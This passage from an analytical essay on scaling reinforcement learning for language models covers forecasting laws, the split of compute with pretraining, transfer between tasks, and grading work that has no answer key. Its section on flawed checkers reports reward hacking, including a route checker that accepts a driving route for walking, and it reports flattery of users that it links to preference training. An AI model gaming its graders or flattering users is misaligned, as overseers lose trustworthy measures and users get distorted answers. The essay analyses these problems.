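| Longer attempts (14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | slower at first, higher ceiling |
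| Larger batches | slower at first, higher ceiling |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| A different way of limiting updates | much higher ceiling |
| Less idle time for the chips | much faster, similar ceiling |
| A different way of scaling the advantages | little effect |

More precise arithmetic brings a surprisingly large gain for what is essentially a bug fix. One program generates the attempts and another trains on them, and rounding makes them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The training procedure uses the ratio between those probabilities, so small errors distort the updates. GRPO limits updates by clipping, which can discard a token's update altogether once its probability has moved too far. Its replacement, CISPO, caps the size of the update instead of discarding it.

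When Khatri and colleagues started from the finished recipe and undid one choice at a time, the ceiling barely moved and most of the differences were in speed. Going back to the older limit on updates lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling about the same. The improvements therefore overlap, so one can't add up their separate effects. The team keeps them all because a choice that seems redundant in one setting can matter in another. For example, the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the small model under the full recipe, but it helped Scout.

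Some methods also did better at first and worse later. Fitting these curves is useful in practice because a developer who picks the method that wins a short test can end up with a lower performance ceiling.

### The log-linear law

Other researchers describe the same kind of data with a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C / C_ref)

Here R₀ is the pass rate at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that both pass@1 and pass@16 rose this way on the model's training problems, and that accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose smoothly. Meta concludes that the model became more reliable without losing diversity in its reasoning. Pass@16 on training problems is weak evidence that diversity was preserved, since Yue and colleagues often saw coverage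 fall behind the base model's only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

A straight line can't hold forever, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. The two laws are nevertheless hard to tell apart over a short range. In the example above, the line that touches the sigmoid at C_mid rises by 23 points per tenfold increase:

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Log-sigmoid law | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
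| 0.5 | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 100 | 59.6% | 86.1% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 109.1% |

They differ by 0.2 points at twice C_mid, but at a hundred times C_mid, one implies that more training barely improves performance and the other that it still improves performance well.

Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on the Qwen model from their coverage experiments. They fitted the curves to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, for nearly twice the compute. Both laws fitted the early data almost perfectly. After step 200, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run also trained on programming levelled off, as the sigmoid predicts. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests and for the average over all tests, but much less so for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had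 mainly fitted their curves to problems like those in training. So had Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a study of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. A good forecast on such problems doesn't imply a good forecast for the skills a general system would need.

Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws from their mathematical model, in which training shifts probability towards strategies that work. As long as the probability of those strategies rises by no more than 30 percentage points, both laws are accurate to within one point. A close fit over a short stretch of training is therefore poor evidence about where the curve will end.

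In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) tested scaling over a much longer range, though not with language models. They trained small networks from scratch to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They used A2C, an older algorithm in which the network learns both to choose actions and to estimate how much reward will follow. The training involved no text or chain of thought.

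Raw game scores were hard to extrapolate, so the team converted them to Elo ratings, as used in chess. Two agents play the same set of levels separately, and the one with the higher score on a level wins it. These ratings rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. At ten times the compute used for fitting, the forecast was about 40 points too high in one game and about 40 too low in the other. At a hundred times, both agents were rated about 80 points below the forecast, which means it overstated their chance of winning a level by about 11 percentage points. The forecasts were still useful and led to a Craftax score of 54.0%, compared with a previous published best of 20.6%, though with over 30 times as much play.

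Although the overall trend was smooth, agents in Craftax first learned to fight enemies, then learned to enter a dungeon and stopped fighting, even though both earned rewards. During this switch, a smaller network did better than a larger one. Zheng and colleagues doubt that one law fits every environment. Language models trained in thousands of environments may show similar interference between skills, but these experiments can't show how common it would be in a pretrained model.

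### A ceiling for one model and one set of tasks

Khatri and colleagues state their law for a fixed model and fixed training data, so the ceiling of 0.645 is not a limit on reinforcement learning in general. In their experiments, more compute meant more passes through the same set of about 52,000 mathematics problems. In the same study, a larger model, longer attempts and a rounding fix all raised the ceiling. Easier validation problems would also have given a higher number.

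Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, ran into a similar limit. (This is a different Cheng.) They spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on the question of how to divide a budget of attempts, which is

problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

As the budget grew, more attempts at each problem became useful, but only up to a point. On the easier set, the researchers tried up to 2,048 attempts per problem and found no benefit beyond 512. They argue that such a limit is expected when the base model and the problems stay the same, just as making a network bigger eventually stops helping if nobody adds data. Extra attempts mostly made the model more consistent on easy problems, while on hard ones, which it had solved in at most one attempt out of 16, they helped it find rare successes and so solve more of the problems.

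When the gains from one set of tasks run out, a developer can add new environments, allow longer attempts or start again from a better base model. Each of these changes starts a new curve with its own ceiling. The optimistic case depends on these successive ceilings continuing to rise, and a law fitted to one run can't predict whether they will.

### Dividing compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning

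The chess experiments by Shen and colleagues address part of that question, because they varied pretraining and reinforcement learning together. This was practical in chess because the models were small, people have recorded huge numbers of games, and a program can check every move. In each puzzle, the model had to find a whole sequence of moves while the environment supplied the opponent's replies. It earned a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The team ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning on models with 20 to 680 million weights.

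Most of these runs ended well before levelling off, so the team used a log-linear law and let its two coefficients depend on pretraining:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute for reinforcement learning. The first term is the pass rate at the reference amount of reinforcement learning compute, which is higher when the loss is lower. The second term is the gain from each further tenfold increase in that compute. This gain is larger for models pretrained on more data (correlation 0.84) and slightly larger for bigger models. For the 20-million-weight model, the only one with long enough runs to fit a sigmoid, lower pretraining loss also predicted a higher ceiling.

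This law makes it possible to estimate the best division of a fixed budget. Suppose that performance rises by *a* points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute P, and by *g* points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute Q. At the best split, moving a little compute from one to the other changes nothing, which requires a/P = g/Q. The share for reinforcement learning is then

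Q / (P + Q) = g / (a + g)

Shen and colleagues used their fitted law to compare many ways of splitting compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning share that gave the best pass@1 rose from about 20% for the 50-million-weight model to 28% for the 680-million-weight one. By the simple formula, these shares imply that a tenfold increase in pretraining helped between 2.6 and 4 times as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. In the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning and sometimes fell slightly, so someone who cares about coverage should put more compute into pretraining.

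The team also checked how training had changed the model's choice of moves. If reinforcement learning were pure sharpening, raising the earlier model's move probabilities to some power, as Karan and Du did with whole answers, would reproduce the trained model. On average the moves did become sharper, but the best power varied a lot from position to position and the overall fit was only moderate. On harder puzzles, training made some wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why pass@16 stayed flat. In their written analysis, the models considered more and better alternatives but looked hardly any further ahead, and they still struggled with continuations of more than five moves. This may matter for AGI because many important tasks require long plans, although small models trained briefly are limited evidence about the largest ones.

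### Ord's comparison with inference compute

Reinforcement learning may be a poor use of compute even if the performance it can reach keeps rising. Ord argues this in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), using the two charts with which OpenAI introduced o1. Each plots AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, over about a hundredfold range. With 100 times as much inference compute, accuracy rises from roughly 20% to 80%. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute, it rises from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes four tenfold increases in compute instead of two, or 10,000-fold instead of 100-fold.

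The figure is a round number. A rise from 33% to 66% over two tenfold increases in compute averages 16.5 points per increase, so a 60-point gain would take 3.6 increases, or a factor of about 4,300. A later chart shows o1 and o3 together rising from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, which implies a factor of about 7,400 for the same gain. Ord also finds that o3, with about ten times o1's reinforcement learning, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same accuracy. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3. He suggests that GPT-5 used another ten times as much reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hadn't published that number, so this comparison only shows that his rule fits what is known.

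He then estimates how much more compute would match one step in the GPT series, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each step used about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier estimates suggest that matching one with inference would take roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases, so it would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

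Why, then, did reasoning models improve so fast? Ord's answer is that reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the training budget, so developers could multiply it many times almost for free. If pretraining costs 1 unit, the arithmetic is:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
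| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

If the trend is a straight line, each row adds the same number of points. The first step requires 9% more training compute, while the last requires more than nine times as much. He therefore expected in late 2025 that there might be another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before further gains required large increases in training compute.

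His other concern is the cost of using the models. In his comparison of two versions of Claude, the one trained to reason did only slightly better at the same answer length. Most of its advantage came from making good use of answers about 30 times longer. A developer pays for training once, but longer answers add to the cost of every use, so training that makes a harder task possible may also make each use much more expensive.

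Ord links the shallow slope to the small amount of information a model gets from each attempt. A commenter on Ord's original post, *How well does RL scale?* (2025), noticed a gap in this explanation. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve on a logarithmic chart would lie further to the right but be just as steep. The curve would be shallower only if learning became less efficient as training went on. That could well happen, but low information per attempt isn't enough to show that it does.

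### The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning

How long reinforcement learning can be scaled up without adding much to the total cost of training depends on how large a share of compute it already uses. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning compute at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They add that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Ord reads a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 as showing about equal compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Most recently, *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the coding-tools company Cursor spent more on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model.

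| Model | Reinforcement learning compute relative to pretraining |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 3.75% |
| Grok 4 | about 100% |
| Composer 1.5 | more than 100% |

Digital Applied generalises from this to the leading laboratories, but one company's disclosure is not enough to support that. A firm that specialises in coding has good reason to devote an unusually large share of its compute to practice in coding environments. In late 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were still somewhat below equal shares, but developers disclose little about these numbers, so outside estimates are mostly guesses.

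The share also depends on whether one counts operations or chip time. Chips spend much of a reinforcement learning run generating attempts token by token, which uses them less efficiently than pretraining does. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning runs at 5 to 20% of a chip's maximum speed and pretraining at 15 to 35%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an operation of reinforcement learning takes twice as much chip time as one of pretraining. A model with 25% of its training operations in reinforcement learning would then use 40% of its training chip time there.

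### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of the argument, including that the gains come largely with longer outputs, but is cautious about the 10,000-fold figure. That figure is based on slopes read from a few points, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. The paper also objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of the original chart. Ord later found a version with relative numbers, which confirmed the hundredfold range, though the small number of points is still a problem.

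Better algorithms could also make performance rise faster with reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI points to the ScaleRL experiments, in which the best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO on a comparable scale. If a developer doubled the reinforcement learning slope in Ord's comparison, 100 times more reinforcement learning compute would help as much as 100 times more inference compute. ScaleRL used much less compute than o3, so nobody knows whether the improvement carries over. But OpenAI had little reason to save compute when reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost, so it probably used some of that compute inefficiently.

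Training tasks may have improved even more than algorithms. According to Epoch AI, developers have since put much of their effort into new kinds of work instead of maximizing performance in mathematics and coding. A curve of AIME scores doesn't measure gains in that work, so it would show almost no progress for a model that had learned to do accounting.

A commenter on the original post raised a more basic objection. A rate of exchange between the two kinds of compute makes sense only for problems that the model can solve by thinking longer. The commenter argued that the old model could not do some tasks however long it thought, and that the purpose of reinforcement learning is to make those tasks possible. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning does this, but replied that one still has to pay for the longer chains of thought it makes possible. He also conceded that a sentence in his conclusion,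 about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence, sounded stronger than he had meant. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about money. The commenter expected people to pay much more for an AI that can do longer and more valuable jobs. Ord doubted this for ordinary users, many of whom pay less than a dollar a day and would have to pay hundreds of dollars a day for a thousandfold increase in inference.

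Falling prices make that less alarming. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability drops roughly five- to tenfold a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at around a third of the cost. At Epoch's estimated rate, a thousandfold increase in inference would cost the same as today's use after three to four years. In his replies to commenters, Ord assumed efficiency gains of about threefold a year, which would make the wait about six years. So the disagreement about prices is mostly about how long the best performance stays expensive. Cheaper inference lets developers run more attempts for the same money, but it doesn't make performance rise any faster with training compute.

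The most important reply is probably that larger or better-trained base models could gain more from reinforcement learning. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If that is right, the charts show what happens when a developer keeps adding reinforcement learning to one base model, which is where one should expect diminishing returns. The chess experiments suggest that with better pretraining, each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would improve performance more. Pretraining seemed to have stalled when Ord wrote, but SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has fixed its problems and can scale pretraining again.

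Ord's own estimates are consistent with this. If 100 times more pretraining helps as much as 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning, then a tenfold increase in pretraining helps three times as much as a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. With *a* three times as large as *g*, the formula for the best split gives reinforcement learning 25% of the compute, which is within the range that Shen and colleagues found for chess. The agreement could be a coincidence, since one number comes from a few OpenAI charts and the other from tiny chess models. If it holds, a developer should raise reinforcement learning quickly to about a quarter of training compute, then increase both stages together. Reinforcement learning would keep contributing, but its compute would grow only as fast as the total training budget.

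## Do the gains carry over to tasks that are hard to check or repeat?

The scaling curves mostly measure performance on tasks that a program can grade, but most human work can't be graded this way. A developer that wants a model to be good at litigation can train it on mathematics and code and hope that the skill carries over. Or it can train the model on litigation directly, but no program can grade a legal brief, and nobody can rerun a trial a thousand times. Neither problem matters much if skill carries over widely enough.

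### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as programming, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry the gain over to the other tasks. The training method was the best predictor of whether the gain carried over. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually improved on other tasks too, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning.

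Those models differed in many other ways, so the team trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, with each method on the same maths problems. Its average maths score rose from 27.7 to 53.8 with reinforcement learning and to 49.8 with imitation. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the average rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1 with imitation. Huan and colleagues think imitation does more damage because it moves the model's internal representations further. That fits their measurements on maths problems, where the shift was 19.2 with imitation and 8.5 with reinforcement learning, but on the tasks that need little reasoning, where the scores differed most, the shifts were almost the same (38.2 and 36.9).

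They summarise transfer in an index:

transferability = (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics) × 100%

For reinforcement learning, the index on the other reasoning tasks was about 80%, which suggests almost complete transfer, but most of that comes from one planning test, ACPBench. The score there rose from 10.7 to 65.4, a relative gain of 511%, while the other three tests in the group gained between 7% and 37%.

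Cheng and colleagues used the same base model as Huan's team and took the maths problems for their coverage experiments from Huan's dataset. They measured the model's starting score on ACPBench as 54.3, compared with 10.7 in Huan's results, and its final score as 66.1. Most of Huan's 55-point gain therefore probably comes from how Huan's team tested the base model. With 54.3 as the starting score, the index drops to about 14%.

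Cheng's Gemma model had the same training but changed in different ways:

| Test | Qwen, Huan | Qwen, Cheng | Gemma, Cheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 → 74.0 | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
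| ToolUse | – | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up statements) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 | 61.2 → 60.2 |

On 8 of Cheng's 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Qwen got better at planning and worse at using tools, and Gemma did the reverse. Both got worse at following instructions. Even the two experiments on the same Qwen model gave conflicting results on following instructions and made-up statements.

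Gemma had gained much less than Qwen in mathematics, so it had less to carry over. It had also already been through some post-training, so it had less to gain from learning to answer in the expected form. These differences could explain why Gemma's gains were small, but not why it got worse. In Cheng and colleagues' model of strategies, training helps on a new task if the strategies it favours also work there, and hurts if they crowd out the ones the task needs. This is plausible, but a developer can't use it to predict which will happen.

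With programming problems added to the training, Qwen's accuracy on the 2024 AIME reached 46.2%, compared with 33.1% after the same number of steps on mathematics alone. But its score for following instructions fell further, to 56.7.

### From one environment to another

An agent in a new environment may face unfamiliar commands as well as an unfamiliar subject. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion weights, in one environment at a time and then tested them in five: an online shop, questions to answer with a search engine, a crafting game, household chores described in text, and a grid world.

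Skill carried over very well within an environment but hardly at all between environments. Training the larger model only on easy shopping tasks raised its success on hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%. Averaged over the ten training runs, the gain was 46 points in the environment the model had trained in and 3.4 points in the others.

The results behind that small average varied widely. Training with the search engine raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6% to 47.1%, while training in the grid world cut it to 10.3%. The grid world gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step and the shop doesn't, so the model may have learned to rely on the list. Training on a mixture of environments gave better results overall. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports signs that agents that gain more in their own environment do worse outside it, but calls this evidence only indicative.

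Chetan Rane, who runs Scale AI's products for agents and training environments, has a similar impression. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that there was proof of some generalisation, "but there are fundamental limitations", and that models were diverging as developers chose different kinds of work to train on. Scale has a commercial interest in this view, because it sells training data and would sell less if a few environments were enough. But Rane also sees what developers order, and at the time of the interview more than half of Scale's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

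### Grading work that has no answer key

If skill doesn't spread by itself, a developer can try to train on the harder-to-check work directly. A program can sometimes check an answer without knowing it beforehand, and *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) builds training environments on this principle. For example, a program can check a finished Sudoku against the rules without solving the puzzle, or differentiate a function and ask the model to integrate the result. Proof checkers such as Lean confirm every step of a proof that the model writes in a formal language, so a developer can reward proofs of statements that nobody has proved before. Some of the mathematical results of 2026 came with proofs in this form. But automatic checking of this kind works only where people can state the rules of success completely.

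For ordinary prose, the grader is usually another model. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) describes a typical combination: exact matching where there is one right answer, test cases for code, and reward models for the rest. The reward model for search tasks learns from pairs of responses with a known preference. It gives each response a score *s*, and training adjusts the scores so that

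P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

matches the recorded preferences. A lead of 2 points means that A should win 88% of the time.

Overall scores like this are vague, so developers also use rubrics, an approach that *CARE-RL* (2026) traces through several recent projects. The criteria for a legal brief might be that it cites the controlling case and answers the other side's main argument. The reward is the share of criteria that the judge model marks as met. According to Patel and AJ, the Qwen team trained Qwen3 in more than 20 domains using exact rules, judges with a reference answer and judges without one. OpenAI used a judge with a rubric to teach its models when to refuse a request, and reported that this carried over to unfamiliar safety scenarios.

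Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of the grader from the effect of the subject. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to open-ended requests:

| Prompts and reward | MATH500 | AIME | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
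|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths, exact checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half maths, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 12.9 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on chat improved mathematics and code about as much as training on mathematics did, although the reward model was never given a right answer. Training on mathematics improved conversation far less than training on chat did. Adding more checkable questions didn't help with conversation either. A model from another group, trained on 46 times as many from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. These results make it less likely that exact checkers alone will be enough, but they are encouraging for developers who are willing to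 use learned ones.

Chat training probably drew out ability that the base model already had rather than teaching it mathematics. Most of the improvement in checkable subjects appeared with only 1,000 prompts, and every combination of prompts and rewards produced it. Training with the exact checker still gave the best results on AIME, the hardest of the maths tests. The conversation scores also come from a judge model, which may have the same biases as the reward model. The trained models wrote longer answers, but chat training was still well ahead on Arena-Hard after scores were adjusted for length and formatting, at 77.0 against 62.8.

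Some rewards ignore correctness altogether. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, reward the shape of a chain of thought. Their program sorts the reasoning steps into a few kinds and links two kinds whenever one directly follows the other. The reward is

C/2 + 1/(1 + L)

where C measures how often the neighbours of one kind of step are also linked to each other, and L is the average number of links between any two kinds. With this reward, Qwen3-4B's average on four maths tests rose from 64.5 to 72.2. Rewarding correct answers took it to 71.7. On open-ended requests, the score rose by about 30% in relative terms.

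A model can't learn new mathematics from a reward that doesn't distinguish valid proofs from invalid ones, so this gain too must come mostly from steering the model towards reasoning it could already do. With enough training, the model might also learn to write well-connected arguments that make no sense.

### Flawed checkers

Some of a checker's mistakes only slow training down. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a judge with 4 billion weights that decides whether an agent has finished a task on a computer. Training the judge raised its agreement with the reference verdicts from 73.7% to 82.0%, and it needed to inspect the live machine to reach 82.0%. Suppose such a judge is wrong about 18% of successes and 18% of failures, and the agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 attempts. The judge approves 82 of the successes and 162 of the 900 failures, so about two thirds of the rewards go to failures. But each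 success has an 82% chance of a reward and each failure only 18%, so training the agent on these rewards still favors success on average.

Grading mistakes do more harm when they follow a pattern. If the judge always passes one kind of failure, that failure is rewarded in 100% of attempts, against 82% for real successes, and training will favour it. For example, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use from XLANG Lab, includes a task to find the shortest walking route, but the checker looks only at the places along the way, so a driving route passes. Human graders can also make consistent mistakes. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users partly to reinforcement learning on user preference data.

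Scaling makes this more likely. A trick that a model stumbles on once in 100,000 attempts would probably never appear in a run of 60,000 attempts, about the size of Yin's. In a run the size of R1-Zero's, about 5.3 million attempts, it would appear about 53 times, even before training made it more common. For this kind of reason, DeepSeek kept its final stage of training with reward models short.

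This teaches a model a fact about one checker that is useless anywhere else. But the model's score in that environment keeps rising, so the developer may mistake the change for progress. The problem is likely to be worst in law, management and research, where good checkers are hardest to write and the optimistic case most depends on models gaining new skills.

Developers can repair checkers, but the work is slow. For each of the 108 tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, a coding agent wrote tests of the scoring rules, two people completed the task, and several leading models attempted it so that the team could look for loopholes. The team also looked for rigid checkers that failed good work over harmless formatting differences.

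### Tasks that nobody can rerun

Even a perfect checker isn't enough if the model can try a task only once. In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task also needs "grindability", meaning that a developer can run many attempts in parallel from the same starting point, in a simulation that behaves the same way each time. GRPO needs this because it compares attempts at the same task. Training a model to build a company with a group of 16 attempts would mean founding 16 companies in the same market at the same moment, then waiting years for the scores.

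Patel adds that real outcomes depend on so many other things that it is hard to tell from a single result which decision mattered. Repeating the attempt with small changes would help, but nobody can rerun a trading day or an election. He asks what training environment could make a model as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson.

His evidence was that computer use, which he considered easy to check, had improved much more slowly than coding. He mainly blamed websites that block bots, but conceded other reasons, such as a shortage of good visual training data and the amount of context that video takes up. The results for *VeriCUA*'s judge suggest that checking isn't always as easy as he assumed. To get around the blocking, developers can have models practise on copies of the websites, but these take a lot of labour to build. Patel predicted rapid progress once AI could write good copies itself.

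AI models had already caught up with people on short computer tasks. OSWorld-Verified consists of desktop tasks that take a person about two minutes. FoxxeLabs' *GPT-5.4 Becomes First AI to Surpass Human Computer Control Performance* reports that GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on it in March 2026, above the human baseline of 72.4%. By August, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

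The evidence from long tasks supported Patel's view much better. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. One is an expense claim that involves receipts, a bank account and an email that changes the task halfway through. In June, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of the tasks. It handled individual clicks and commands well, but it forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when it should have asked, and skipped the final check. Agents spent under 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. Optimists expect practice in coding to teach models the habits that prevent these failures, but in June those habits had not carried over reliably.

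Scores have risen a lot since then. The figures below come from *OSWorld 2.0*, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and a leaderboard kept by Steel. Partial scores give credit for each checkpoint the agent reaches.

| System | Partial score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | – |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% |
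| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI used the part of the benchmark that works offline, and Anthropic changed some tasks and some of the grading for Fable 5.1. The partial scores also make the systems look better than they are, since Simular's agent earned 73.0% while finishing little more than a quarter of the tasks.

Still, computer use doesn't appear to be falling further behind coding now. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the computer-use score rose by 6.9 points. On three coding tests in the same announcement, DeepSWE, FrontierCode Main and Terminal-Bench 4.0, the gains were 1.4, 5.8 and 20.6 points. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but coding didn't consistently gain more. Patel's description of slow progress was fair for long jobs when he wrote it but is now out of date.

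Patel's explanation has held up better than his example. *OSWorld 2.0* hosts its own versions of 31 web services to make its tasks repeatable, because live sites change their layout, block bots and can't be reset. Kantrowitz gives the example of trainers who build environments covering almost every step a user might take on a banking website. OpenAI's Mia Glaese told Fortune (2026) that the company had gone from "aspirationally training for computer use" to providing everyday value. If computer use improved because developers turned it into something a model can practise thousands of times, that is what Patel predicted.

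Imitation websites can also teach skills that work elsewhere. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) compared agents trained on imitation sites with and without a step to verify that the sites worked properly. The paper's full method, which included verification, raised success on three outside benchmarks by 6.2, 14.2 and 16.5 points over training on the raw sites. The two larger gains came on the benchmarks that most resembled the training sites.

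None of this helps with an election or a new company, because nobody knows how to build an accurate simulation of either. A developer could use language models to simulate customers or voters, but the agent would then learn what persuades language models. For such tasks, the optimistic case has to rely on gains carrying over from other tasks.

### Whether variety produces transfer

Optimists can fairly object that Xi's agents each practised in a single environment, while their own case depends on training in thousands. *RLVE* is the most direct test so far of whether adding environments helps. Zeng and colleagues trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, under otherwise identical conditions, and tested them on 50 environments not used in training. Each increase in the number of environments improved the results for all four models. Even a single environment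 can generate unlimited problems, so the improvement came from variety rather than from more material.

The team also continued training a small model whose progress on its original 136,000 problems had stalled. Training it on 400 environments raised its average on six outside reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. More training on the original problems had raised it by only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours.

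*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar result from a smaller experiment. A Llama model trained on 20,000 synthetic programming problems of four kinds did better on maths tests than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems. *EnvFactory* (2026) found that agents got better at unfamiliar tools as the number of environments grew from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The second increase helped less, which the paper interprets as diminishing returns, but it was also smaller, at 10 environments rather than 25.

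These results support the optimists on the direction of the effect but give little evidence of how far it reaches. All of Zeng's environments were self-contained puzzles with exact checkers, and the 50 held-back ones came from the same collection. Solving new puzzles after practising on 256 others doesn't show that a model can negotiate a contract. Zeng and colleagues name creative writing and long research reports as open problems because even controlling the difficulty of such tasks is hard. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that practice in worlds with different rules is what matters, and that many projects that claim to scale environments only add tasks under the same rules. It also notes that the performance of today's agents often collapses when the rules change.

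The leading developers' models have been trained on far more, and they are improving at work that is hard to grade. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on long projects from consulting, finance and design. The gain was 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 tasks from 55 professional fields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). But OpenAI says it trained the model to follow the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting. The gains are therefore good evidence that developers can train for such work directly, but not that skill carries over from other tasks.

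A developer could settle much of this by training several models with equal compute on different numbers of environments, leaving whole professions, such as law, out of the training. Experts would then grade the models' work in those professions without knowing which model produced it. The starting model would need careful prompting, so that learning the expected format wasn't mistaken for transfer. Some of the test tasks should also run for weeks and allow only one attempt. If the grades kept rising with the number of environments, it would matter little that developers can't repeat events such as elections for training. If the grades levelled off, developers would have no way to train a model for tasks that happen only once.

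## Does each generation of models help to train a stronger one?

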